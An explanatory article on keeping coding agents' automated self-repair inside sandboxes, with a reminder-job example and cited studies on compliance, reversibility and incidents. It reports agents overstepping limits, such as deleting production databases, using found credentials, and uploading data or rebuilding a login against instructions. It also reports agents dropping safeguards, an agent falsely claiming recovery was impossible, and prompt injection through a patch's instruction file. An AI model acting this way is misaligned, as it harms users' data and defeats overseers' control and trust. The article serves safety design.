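# Sandboxed self-repair by coding agents: keeping automated fixes away from production and from outbound messages

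## What self-repair by a coding agent is, and what the rule forbids

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next step. Some coding agents also perform self-repair, which many authors call self-healing. When the agent notices that a program has failed, it changes the code, the configuration or the state of the system to fix the failure, then tries again, without a person asking each time.

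A common rule confines self-repair to a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't access the systems that real users depend on or send messages to anyone. The rule is needed because a repair is a guess until somebody has checked it, and an agent that can act outside the sandbox will sometimes act on wrong guesses.

### A reminder job that stops at 4,000

Suppose a booking service has 12,000 customers. Every night a scheduled program, the reminder job, works down the customer list and texts each person about their booking. One night, at two in the morning with nobody watching, it crashes after 4,000 messages because the next record lacks a phone number. The company has told a coding agent to repair the job whenever it fails.

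*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists bursts of empty fields among the common reasons that data pipelines break, and notes that the visible symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. Here the reminder job crashes, but the cause may be a sign-up form that stopped requiring a phone number last week. Even this small case therefore has more than one possible repair.

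### The repair loop

Whatever the agent decides to mend, it goes round the same cycle:

1. It observes a failure. A monitor reports that the reminder job has exited with an error, and the agent receives the error text and the log.
2. It diagnoses. It reads the code around the failing line and looks for what is different about record 4,001.
3. It changes something, for instance by adding a check that skips records without a number.
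4. It runs the job again.
5. It checks the result. If the job still fails, the new error goes back to step 2 and the loop turns once more.

The simplest form of self-repair is a retry with the error message attached. The *gpt_engineer.tools.custom_steps.self_heal* function in gpt-engineer, an open-source code generator, runs a program, passes any error output back to the model with instructions to fix it, and stops after a set number of attempts. The "healer" agent that Just AI documents can do more. It can edit nearly any project file, run shell commands, restart the crashed process, look for missing settings and commit the fixes it accepts. After three failed attempts, it reports the project as broken and stops, because otherwise it might loop forever.

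Research systems put more structure into the diagnosis. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes RepairAgent, which has tools for searching code, running tests and trying out fixes. It states hypotheses about the bug and revises them as it works. A controller limits which tools it may use at each phase, from understanding the bug to trying a fix. RepairAgent fixed 164 bugs in Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs, including 39 that earlier techniques had failed to fix.

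For systems in daily operation, Eshun and colleagues describe a longer loop of eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify, and learn. The "approve" stage, which the bare retry loop lacks, is a gate between planning a repair and carrying it out, where a policy determines whether a human must confirm.

Step 5 is harder than it looks, because "the job works now" needs a standard. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of the field, defines repair as turning unacceptable behavior into acceptable behavior *according to a specification*. One test checks for the original bug, and others check for any new bugs the repair has introduced. The specification may be as thin as "the program shall not crash", which a reminder job can satisfy without sending any reminders.

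### Code, running state, and the agent itself

An agent may repair three quite different things, and the risks differ with them.

The agent may repair source code, which Monperrus calls behavioral repair. One standard repair in his survey adds a condition before an existing statement so that the statement runs only when it safely can, which seems to be what the reminder job needs. Code repair can happen away from the live system, on a developer's machine or a test server.

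The agent may repair the state of a running program, meaning what the program holds in memory, how far it has got, and which settings it is using. Restarting the reminder job at customer 4,002 is a state repair. State repairs need their own rules because, by definition, they happen on the running system.

Fixing a program's code does not fix the state its failure left behind, though the two are easily confused. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a debugger that catches an error inside a running Python program and hands the evidence to a coding agent. The paper grades such systems by six stages of capability: recording the failure, diagnosing it, recommending an action, modifying the source, reproducing the failure before and after the change, and finally activating the patch in the running program and recovering the failed call. The paper's own system has no mechanism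 for the last stage. Functions already loaded into memory do not change when their source file is rewritten, and replaying a failed call safely requires knowing whether it had any effects before it failed. In the reminder job, correcting the code does not show who has already received a text.

Finally, the agent may repair its own instructions or tools, or those of another agent. A repair to an agent's instructions affects every repair that agent makes afterwards. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a supervising program that reads the exported log of a test agent. The test agent, which sets reminders, was announcing success an average of 97 seconds before the backend confirmed it. The supervisor drafted new text for one marked section of the agent's prompt, with a check that aborts the update if even one byte changes in the section defining the agent's core identity. It also proposed code changes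 without editing the files. The test used a single synthetic trace of twelve events, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works.

Authors disagree about terminology. Monperrus lists healing, patching, recovery and immunity as words for the same broad idea, while *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (2020) uses "self-healing" for operations that don't change the code and "self-repair" for those that do. In the broad sense, self-repair covers code, state and the agent's own parts.

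### The words that the rule depends on

| Term | Meaning | Example from the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The systems and data that real users depend on | The live database of 12,000 customers |
| Staging | A copy of the production system for trials, which may or may not be truly separate from it | A trial copy of the reminder job that still uses the live texting account |
| Sandbox | An environment in which something the agent cannot change limits its files, network access and credentials | A virtual machine with the job's code, invented customers and no route out |
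| Credential | A password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system | The key with which the job orders texts from the phone company |
| Outbound message | Anything that goes to a person or system outside the sandbox, including emails, chat posts, payment requests, public comments and webhook calls (automatic notices from one program to another) | One reminder text to one customer |
| Patch | The change to code or configuration that a repair produces | Two new lines that skip a record without a phone number |
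| Pull request | A proposed patch that waits for review before it joins the main code | Those two lines, waiting for a developer in the morning |
| Prompt injection | Text in material the agent reads that steers it as if it were an instruction | A customer's note with the words "text everyone again" |

People use "sandbox" loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gathers several definitions in its entry *Sandbox*. Two of them describe a controlled environment that keeps software from all resources "except those for which the software is authorized". They don't specify which resources those are, so a virtual machine with the production password in a settings file could qualify. The rule for self-repair specifies which resources the agent is authorized to use.

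### The two bans

The rule consists of two separate bans:

1. **No production access.** The agent cannot read from, write to or log in to any production system, and no credential in the sandbox works on one.
2. **No outbound messages.** Nothing that runs in the sandbox can send anything to a person or a system outside it.

An agent that obeys only one of the two bans can still cause the harm the other is meant to prevent. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes the cloud sandbox of a commercial coding agent. Mistral advises customers to give it only test or minimal credentials and to keep production secrets out, which amounts to the first ban, given as advice. But the sandbox has outbound internet access so that the agent can install packages and call public services, and customers cannot yet restrict it to a list of approved addresses. An agent there could fully obey the first ban and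 still post data to a stranger's server. Less obviously, if the booking service's agent can write to the live database but cannot send texts, it can still clear the marks that show who has had a reminder, and the next run of the ordinary job will then send duplicates.

The rule still leaves the agent a good deal of room to work. It may read logs that a person or a separate program has exported from production and copied into the sandbox. It may run the reminder job against invented customers any number of times, and it may crash, restart and rewrite the job. It may also propose a patch.

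The agent can use that last permission without breaking the second ban if it only writes the patch to a file. A program outside the sandbox, which the agent cannot control, then collects the file and opens the pull request, so the agent itself sends nothing out. AI Hero, a training site for developers, points out that no sandbox contains actions that are allowed to leave it. For example, an agent with credentials for the code repository can push to it. Someone therefore has to decide what may leave the sandbox before considering how strong the sandbox is.

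Many teams use a looser rule. Future AGI, a vendor, quotes the programmer Simon Willison as allowing agents into "test or staging environments where any damage can be well contained", which is sound as long as staging is actually separate from production. Microsoft allows more access with its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems. The agent can read production freely because it needs live evidence to investigate live incidents, but its changes wait for human approval and deletions are blocked. Under the two-ban rule, an agent loses that evidence and works somewhat more slowly, but nobody has to judge each action individually.

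### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a sandbox

Writing "do not touch production and do not send messages" in the agent's instructions, with no other safeguard, would be much easier and would often work. Zed, which makes a code editor, acknowledges that telling an agent to leave certain files alone is often enough.

How often coding agents follow written instructions is difficult to pin down. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 of the standing instructions that developers write for coding agents against the code changes the agents then made. Average compliance was 59.8%, but the spread matters more, since agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. These figures do not measure obedience to a safety ban. Most of the instructions concerned coding style, tests or documentation, only 18 concerned security, and half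 had three or fewer relevant changes to check. In a manual sample, about three in ten of the checking scripts did not faithfully implement the instruction. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a written instruction alone to stop an agent. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also reports that, on system tasks, coding agents disturbed the environment around their task in up to 53% of cases, by installing packages or switching the code to another version. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but they are the kind of unrequested action the rule has to stop.

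Making a repair agent more obedient may not be enough, because it runs so often that even rare failures add up. Suppose the booking service's agent follows "send nothing" on 999 nights out of 1,000, with each night independent of the others. Over a year of nightly repairs, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

Some failures are not ordinary disobedience. Microsoft recounts how its agent, asked to interpret a screenshot and lacking a tool for images, uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. The prompt banned this, but the network did not block it. No attacker was involved in that case, but an attacker can make matters worse because the agent also reads material that strangers can write. Zed gives the example of a contributor whose proposed patch includes an altered instruction file, which makes an agent asked to review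 the patch upload a secret key instead. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* states that there is no reliable way to guarantee that hidden text will never steer an agent.

Filters on the agent's commands also fall short. Zed points out that an agent barred from running commands that begin with `git` can still write and run a small script that calls `git`. A separate folder doesn't confine the agent either. Zhang and Jiang's debugger asks the model to test its repairs in disposable copies, without writing real data or calling outside services, but they acknowledge that such requests are "prompt-level policies, not enforceable tool admission". Even an enforced control fails if the agent has access to it. When an access token expired during one of Microsoft's early tests, the agent read the source code of the software controlling it, rebuilt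 the login procedure, had a researcher complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later. This is why the definition of a sandbox requires limits that *the agent cannot change*.

### The reminder job, with and without the rule

Without the rule, the agent may test its patch by rerunning the real job from the start, which would send 4,000 people a second text at two in the morning. It may fill the empty field with a made-up number, so that a stranger receives a customer's booking details, or delete the faulty record and the customer's reservation with it. It may also obey the note that asks it to text everyone again. With the rule, the other 8,000 customers get no reminder until someone wakes up and reviews the patch, and some of them miss their bookings. The repair can still go wrong, too. The invented customers in the sandbox may all have phone numbers, in which case the agent never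 sees the crash and fixes something else. The patch may skip the faulty record without reporting it, so nobody asks that customer for a number. The supposed sandbox may be the staging copy, which contains the live texting key. A developer may also approve a correct patch but restart the job from the first customer, sending the same 4,000 people a second text.

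## Why repairs made on live systems go wrong

On an ordinary night, the reminder job does roughly what its author intended, on the kind of data its author expected. A repair at two in the morning is riskier for three reasons. It starts from a state nobody planned, with a third of the customers already texted and a record that shouldn't exist. The agent is trying to make an error disappear, which is not quite the same as making the job work correctly. And if its first fix fails, the agent will try another.

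A wrong guess that would only waste a few minutes of computing in a sandbox can harm users on a live system. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live deployment on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code, and told it to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent modified existing code anyway. It also imported a library without checking whether the library would work on that service. Production crashed, and the developer needed an emergency rollback. A trial run in a faithful copy of the deployment should have exposed the bad import without affecting users.

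### A state nobody planned

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gives the first-hand account. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, despite eleven warnings from SaaStr in capital letters. SaaStr had not realized that the development and live versions of the app shared a single database.

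SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked", which does little to explain what the program did. The agent also wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible, and SaaStr nearly believed it. Replit's rollback feature restored the data, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that the quick-start documentation described this feature. The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin said that the app was a demo, though the deleted data was real and he had lost about 100 hours of work. Replit soon began giving apps separate databases for development and production.

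In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July 2025 Replit incident offline to test whether the shared database was to blame. They gave agents a bug to fix in a project under a code freeze, where running the project's tests wiped the production database. The control differed only in that its tests used a temporary database. Agents running on current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The agent doesn't have to panic for this to happen. It runs the tests, as anybody fixing a bug would, and the tests delete the data. Wang and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs, so the rebuild can't establish what happened in the original incident, but it shows that a shared database is enough to cause the harm.

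They did the same for 96 incidents in all. Agents on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, against at most 1% once the hazard was removed. Of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody in the real world, 62 involved no attacker. Every incident was collected because something had gone wrong, so these rates do not show how often everyday repairs fail. The incidents also qualify the claim about unplanned states. SaaStr's shared database was already a hazard during ordinary work, before anything had failed. The repair did not create that hazard, but repairs send agents into test suites, resets and migrations, where such hazards tend to be.

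Warning an agent about a hazard can reduce harm. When Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that left out the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. But people can only warn an agent about hazards they know of, and SaaStr didn't know about the one it faced.

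A year after the Replit case, an agent made a similar mistake while doing repair work. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July 2026. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the schema, the layout of the tables, on its own. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that compares two versions of a schema. Prisma does this using a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the project's recorded changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

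The lost data included users, reviews, likes and nearly 130 entries about software tools, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on the developer's Reddit post. Two tables vanished completely because the project's recorded changes were out of date and had never included them. In the post, which the AI Incident Database excerpts, the developer reports losing the database ten minutes after first trying the tool. Unlike the Replit agent, this agent reported the damage at once and accepted the blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

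An instruction to change nothing might not have prevented this, since comparing two schemas doesn't sound like a change. The danger came from combining one setting of a harmless-looking command with a credential that worked on production. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, similarly describes agent failures in general as combinations of a model's behavior with the credentials and access somebody gave it. A less well documented case comes from *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user writes that an agent troubleshooting an administrator's login tried to reset the password and deleted every table in the process. Nobody seems to have verified the claim.

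### Errors that disappear for the wrong reason

Suppose a nightly revenue report keeps failing because five orders have negative totals, and somebody tells an agent to make it work again. If the agent deletes those orders, the report runs and the alert clears, but the company loses five sales records that it may need for its accounts. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) uses this task in an experiment and calls the hazard "fixing by deleting". A monitor's alert usually gives an agent about as much information as that instruction.

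Agents can satisfy such a goal by dropping a safeguard as well as by dropping data. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents drop safeguards. They wrote twelve task templates, four each for editing files, uploading files and querying databases. The agent must back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate its access before querying a database. The researchers ran every task with no faults, with random faults, and with faults in the service that provided the protective step. Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition, for a total of 756 runs, of which 747 ended normally. The researchers judged each run from the actual files, uploads and queries rather than from the agent's own claims.

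| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing at any point | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protecting service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

When the scanner was down, some agents uploaded the document without a scan. Agents dropped protections most often in database tasks (22.2% of runs with the protecting service broken) and least often in file editing (9.5%). Of the 50 runs in which an agent dropped a protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task. Anyone who checked only whether the task was completed would have counted those 39 as successful recoveries.

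The paper presents this as a possible attack. Someone who shares a scanning service with the victim could use up its quota and wait for the agent to work around the scanner, without writing any malicious instructions. The same thing can happen without an attacker, because scanners also go down on their own.

Clearer information about the failure did not reliably help. In a follow-up with four of the models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how the failure was reported and sometimes supplied signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent continued with unprotected operations after receiving a valid message that the protection was not in place. Every drop in protection came in a new response that the model wrote after being told of the failure, so these were not commands already queued when the service broke.

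The results support the argument about repair, but less strongly than a comparison of 41 runs with 9 would suggest. The agents skipped the protection in 84 of the 251 runs where nothing had failed, about a third, and breaking the protecting service raised that share by about 16 percentage points. Part of the gap also arose because the two kinds of fault reached the agent at different rates. The models differed widely. With the protecting service broken, the share of unprotected runs rose by 58.3 points for Qwen Plus, while DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of 36 runs it had skipped the protection from the start. None of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better. The agents were also working around a broken tool, which is similar to repairing a broken program but not the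 same.

An agent can try to work around a denied request as well as a malfunction. In the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues, small models with restricted accounts sometimes came across a planted administrator password, mostly after the database had denied them a request. They used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Kaya and colleagues also describe a coding agent at PocketOS that got stuck on mismatched credentials during a staging task, found a token elsewhere, and used it to delete the production volume.

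### ARGUS, a gate in front of each action

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is a system called ARGUS. It leaves the agent free to replan but attaches the safety conditions to the actions themselves, so that a new plan can't leave them behind. It has three parts:

1. **A record of conditions.** The people who run the system write down in advance what must be true before each sensitive action. Before an agent edits a file, for example, an identical copy of the original must exist. If the backup tool fails, the condition simply stays unmet. Calling the tool proves nothing, and only the copy itself counts.
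2. **A rehearsal.** The agent can submit a recovery plan, which ARGUS runs in an isolated copy of the files and records. Copying a file and then editing it passes. Editing it and then copying it fails, even though both plans contain the same two operations and leave a backup file behind.
3. **A check at the moment of action.** Just before each real action ARGUS checks the conditions again, because a file may have changed since the scan, or somebody may have withdrawn a permission. Ordinary tool calls go through the same check, so the agent can't avoid it by skipping the rehearsal.

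In a separate test of 864 runs, four models worked with and without the gate. Agents violated a protection 97 times in the 288 runs without it and never in the 576 runs with it. According to the paper, a correctly built gate should have zero violations, and the result is not evidence of completeness in production. The gate's effect on task completion is more informative. When the gate only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks under faults. When it also listed the unmet conditions and how to meet them, GPT-4o mini finished 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The rehearsal contributed little to this improvement, since ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment.

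Permissions can also expire during a recovery. In scripted tests, a version of ARGUS that didn't recheck permissions let through all 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions, while a version that did recheck rejected them all.

ARGUS is attractive for live repair because it lets the agent work in production, but it covers only operations that somebody has registered with it and conditions that somebody has thought of. For the reminder job, the useful condition would be "don't text anyone who has already had tonight's reminder". To have that condition in place before the accident, the company would have had to foresee a crash at record 4,001 followed by a restart from the top, and to keep a reliable record of who had received what. The less anyone has planned for the state a repair starts from, the less likely it is that somebody has written the right condition.

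### Repairs repeat

Common toolkits for building agents offer automatic retries much like gpt-engineer's. For example, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a Google plugin that retries a failed tool call up to three times.

A retry can duplicate an action that already went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that succeed but return an error or a timeout to the agent. If the phone company accepts a reminder text but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries sends the customer the same text twice. The paper's remedy is to check whether the intended result already exists before retrying. This works when the agent has something to check, such as a delivery log.

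Whether an agent's choices get worse with repeated failures depends on the model. In the follow-up by Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped its protections in 7 of 36 runs when the protecting service failed once, in 16 when it could fail twice, and in 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping them in 13, 10 and 11 runs. When the service could fail three times, Qwen Plus dropped its protections after the first failure in all 11 runs. A limit on retries would therefore have helped with DeepSeek V4 Pro but done little for Qwen Plus.

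Repeated repairs can do great harm even when each one is sensible and no AI is involved. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents virtual disks called volumes and keeps copies of each volume on several machines. When one machine loses contact with another that holds a copy, it treats the other as failed, looks for free space elsewhere, and makes a new copy there. Amazon calls this re-mirroring. The machine normally finds space within milliseconds, and customers can't use the affected data until then.

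AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes an outage that began at 12:47 a.m. on 21 April 2011. During a routine upgrade in one group of data centers in the eastern United States, somebody diverted traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it, and many machines lost contact with one another. Staff reversed the mistake and the network recovered, but a large number of machines then began looking for free storage space at the same time. The space ran out, and the machines that had found none kept searching in a loop. About 13% of the volumes in that group of data centers became unusable.

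The repairs then caused more failures. The machines did not wait long enough between searches, and the flood of requests triggered a rare bug that crashed some of them, so even more volumes needed new copies. Requests to create volumes piled up in a control system that served the whole region, so customers whose data centers were healthy got errors too. Staff blocked those requests at 2:40, began cutting off the damaged cluster at 8:20, and found a way to stop the pointless searching only at 11:30, almost eleven hours after the original mistake. In the end, AWS could not restore 0.07% of the volumes in that group of data centers to a consistent state.

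The repair rule was sound for a single failed machine but failed when thousands of volumes needed it at once. A sandbox rehearsal with one failed machine would have succeeded and missed the problem. Amazon's fixes were to add spare capacity, wait longer between attempts, and try reconnecting to the old copies before making new ones. A sandbox keeps an unproven repair away from users, but it can show what a thousand simultaneous repairs will do to a shared system only if the trial includes that load.

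### People make these mistakes too

Human engineers make these mistakes too. They get paged at two in the morning, confuse one database with another, and restart jobs from the beginning. The Amazon outage began with a person's mistake, and when responders tried to reconnect the damaged cluster, their first limits on its traffic were too crude and they had to develop finer ones. Webster (2011), in *Questions linger about Amazon outage*, calls human error "long known as the leading cause of large system failures", although he gives no figures. Agents also get blamed for what people did. When Wang and colleagues checked news reports against their sources, they found a headline saying an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error.

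The objection is a good one. Ma and colleagues didn't test human engineers on their twelve tasks, so their results can't show that an agent is more careless per repair than a tired person, and the agent may well be less careless.

The case for confining agents rests more on how quickly and how often they make changes. Suppose a person and an agent are equally careful, and one live change in 500 does serious damage. An engineer who makes 20 emergency changes a year has about a 4% chance of doing serious damage at least once (1 − 0.998²⁰). An agent that tries three changes a night makes 1,095 a year, so its chance is about 89%, though it may also fix far more. A company that would never wake an engineer for a minor warning will let an agent deal with it, so both changes to production and accidents become more frequent. If the agent tries its fixes in a sandbox instead, at most one patch a night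 has to reach production, and a person can read it first.

Repairs on live systems can go wrong too quickly for people to intervene. The developer in the Opus 5 case lost the database ten minutes after trying the tool. At Amazon, the machines searched continuously for space during the almost two hours staff needed to take the first step that protected other customers.

Mistakes also repeat across copies of a model, and many companies can be running the same model at the same time. An engineer who has wiped a production database is unlikely to forget it, but more than a year after the Replit deletion made the news, agents on current models still wiped the rows in about half of the rebuilt sessions.

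If people make the same mistakes, that is also a reason to keep their untested repairs off production, as many companies already do with test environments and reviews. SaaStr reached roughly this conclusion after its own loss and asked for controls on critical systems that block unauthorized changes, whoever makes them.

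## Which actions can be undone

A repair agent's wrong guesses are acceptable as long as somebody can undo their effects. If the agent breaks a file in the sandbox, it can restore the old version and try again, but nobody can take back a text that a customer has read. It therefore helps to sort the agent's possible actions by whether anyone can undo them before deciding what a sandbox must block.

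A reversible action can do more harm than an irreversible one. A mistaken charge can be refunded, but it may make a customer's rent payment bounce before the refund arrives. A text wishing someone a nice day is irreversible but harmless.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

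| Class | What recovery takes | Default for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact prior state, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
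| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort (this class includes changes to access and credentials) | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect, as with a disclosure | Never act alone |

An action with several effects is classified by its worst effect, and an unclassified action counts as R4. That default is awkward for coding agents, because much of their work is running scripts they have just written. A rule can put "send a text" in R4, but no list can cover every script. Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, may call a function that changes something. It is more practical to build the sandbox so that nothing inside it can do worse than R1, and to apply the classes to the few actions that cross its boundary.

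### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action restorable:

1. A version history, or a copy from before the action, records the prior state in full.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Live systems often meet one condition but not another. The phone company's delivery log may show which 4,000 customers got a reminder, but those customers have already read it. The booking service may have a perfect backup of its customer database, but if only an administrator can restore it, a deletion is R3 for the agent.

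Letting the agent restore the backup would require giving it write access to production, which the rule bans. In a sandbox, the agent can have full authority over the files, and nobody outside sees its changes.

### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible.

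These draft labels describe what the tools can do, but agents may rarely take the irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, only a tiny fraction of the actions, such as messages to outside recipients, were irreversible.

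The labels are also uncertain. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Even the matches don't independently confirm the labels, given Sufi's coauthorship and reliance on AI suggestions. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate for the whole registry could be quite different.

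The review kept 28 of the 34 sampled tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but only 1 of the 31 in R1. Some of the differences depended on who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. People can apparently recognize harmless and irreversible tools fairly well, but a "restorable" label should be tested in the environment where the agent will work.

Tool makers can mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but the protocol's specification warns against relying on marks from untrusted sources. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into classes, the result differed from their registry for 118 of 481 tools, partly because no combination of marks translates to "compensable".

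An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but the requested address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, including some under attack. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Requiring approval before every write would have paused 18 of those actions. A stricter rule, which also required approval for any fetch to an unapproved address after the agent had read data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule required only nine more approvals.

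Both rules, however, would have required human approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run, which is impractical overnight, when nobody may be available to give it. Metere (2026) also warns in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that people who must approve every irreversible call end up approving them without proper review. For unattended repair, making irreversible actions impossible is safer than asking for approval each time.

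### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Restoring a live customer table from a copy made before the agent's repair removes the agent's mistake but also erases any changes customers have made since the copy. If the agent changes the table at 2:00 and a customer cancels a booking at 2:30, restoring the earlier copy at 3:00 erases the cancellation.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small text files. They applied an agent's edit, in some trials added a later edit by somebody else, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

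- **Restoring the whole saved file** erased the later work in all eight trials that contained any.
- **Restoring the file only if nobody had touched it since** preserved the later work but left the agent's mistake in place.
- **A three-way merge**, which compares the saved original with both later versions, removed the mistake and preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

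Version control can undo the wrong change. In Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, each saved version is called a commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a similar result for changes to an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Each of 300 tasks required undoing one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot lost the later change every time. Restoring only the parts the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the two changes affected different parts, but in only 159 when they affected the same part.

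These difficulties all come from somebody else working on the same data. If each agent has its own sandbox, restoring everything is safe, so even the crudest undo is enough.

### Can a correction undo an email?

Authors who classify agents' actions disagree about email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise classes a mistaken notification as compensable by a cancellation message. But Metere writes that "Sending an email is irreversible." Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that blocks risky tool calls, gives every external side effect a reversibility score of zero.

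Zhai and colleagues also write that no planner can unsend a delivered email, so the authors agree on the facts. They differ over what an undo has to achieve. For Zhai and colleagues, compensation works if it leaves the world in a state acceptable under the user's latest instructions. Metere asks whether the software running the agent can restore the prior state on its own. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone outside has seen the change.

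Whether a sent message can be undone depends on whether the recipient's knowledge of it must be undone too. A correction may be enough if only the sender's goals count, but no later message can remove what the recipient has learned. The number of classes explains only part of the disagreement. Metere has two, so an action that can only be compensated for has to count as irreversible, but Waghmare and Sufi have a compensable class and still keep email out of it.

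How much a correction can repair depends on the mistake. If a reminder job texts a customer the wrong appointment time, a prompt correction repairs nearly all the damage, provided the customer reads it before setting out. If the job texts a stranger the customer's name and when they will be away from home, a correction can't make the stranger forget that information and may draw attention to it.

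The stricter view is better for a repair agent because the agent has to decide whether to send a message before it knows which kind of mistake it might be making. A correction is also an outbound message, so a company that relies on corrections must leave the channel open to an agent that has just misused it.

Even Waghmare and Sufi's strict scheme has a gap, because when a change happens to trigger a notification, it classifies the action by the change alone. If a booking system automatically texts customers whenever their booking changes, an agent's edit to a booking might count as R1 although it sends a text. The ban on outbound messages covers that text, however indirectly the agent caused it.

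Zhai and colleagues also argue that better planning cannot remove these costs once the agent has acted. If an irreversible action conflicts with what the user wants, no model can fully satisfy the user afterwards, and the only remedy is to change the tools beforehand. They describe a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) ÷ (all available tools)

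If an agent has eight tools whose actions can be undone, plus one that sends texts and one that orders payments, the ratio of reversible tools to all tools is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If a sandbox removes the last two, the ratio rises to 1.

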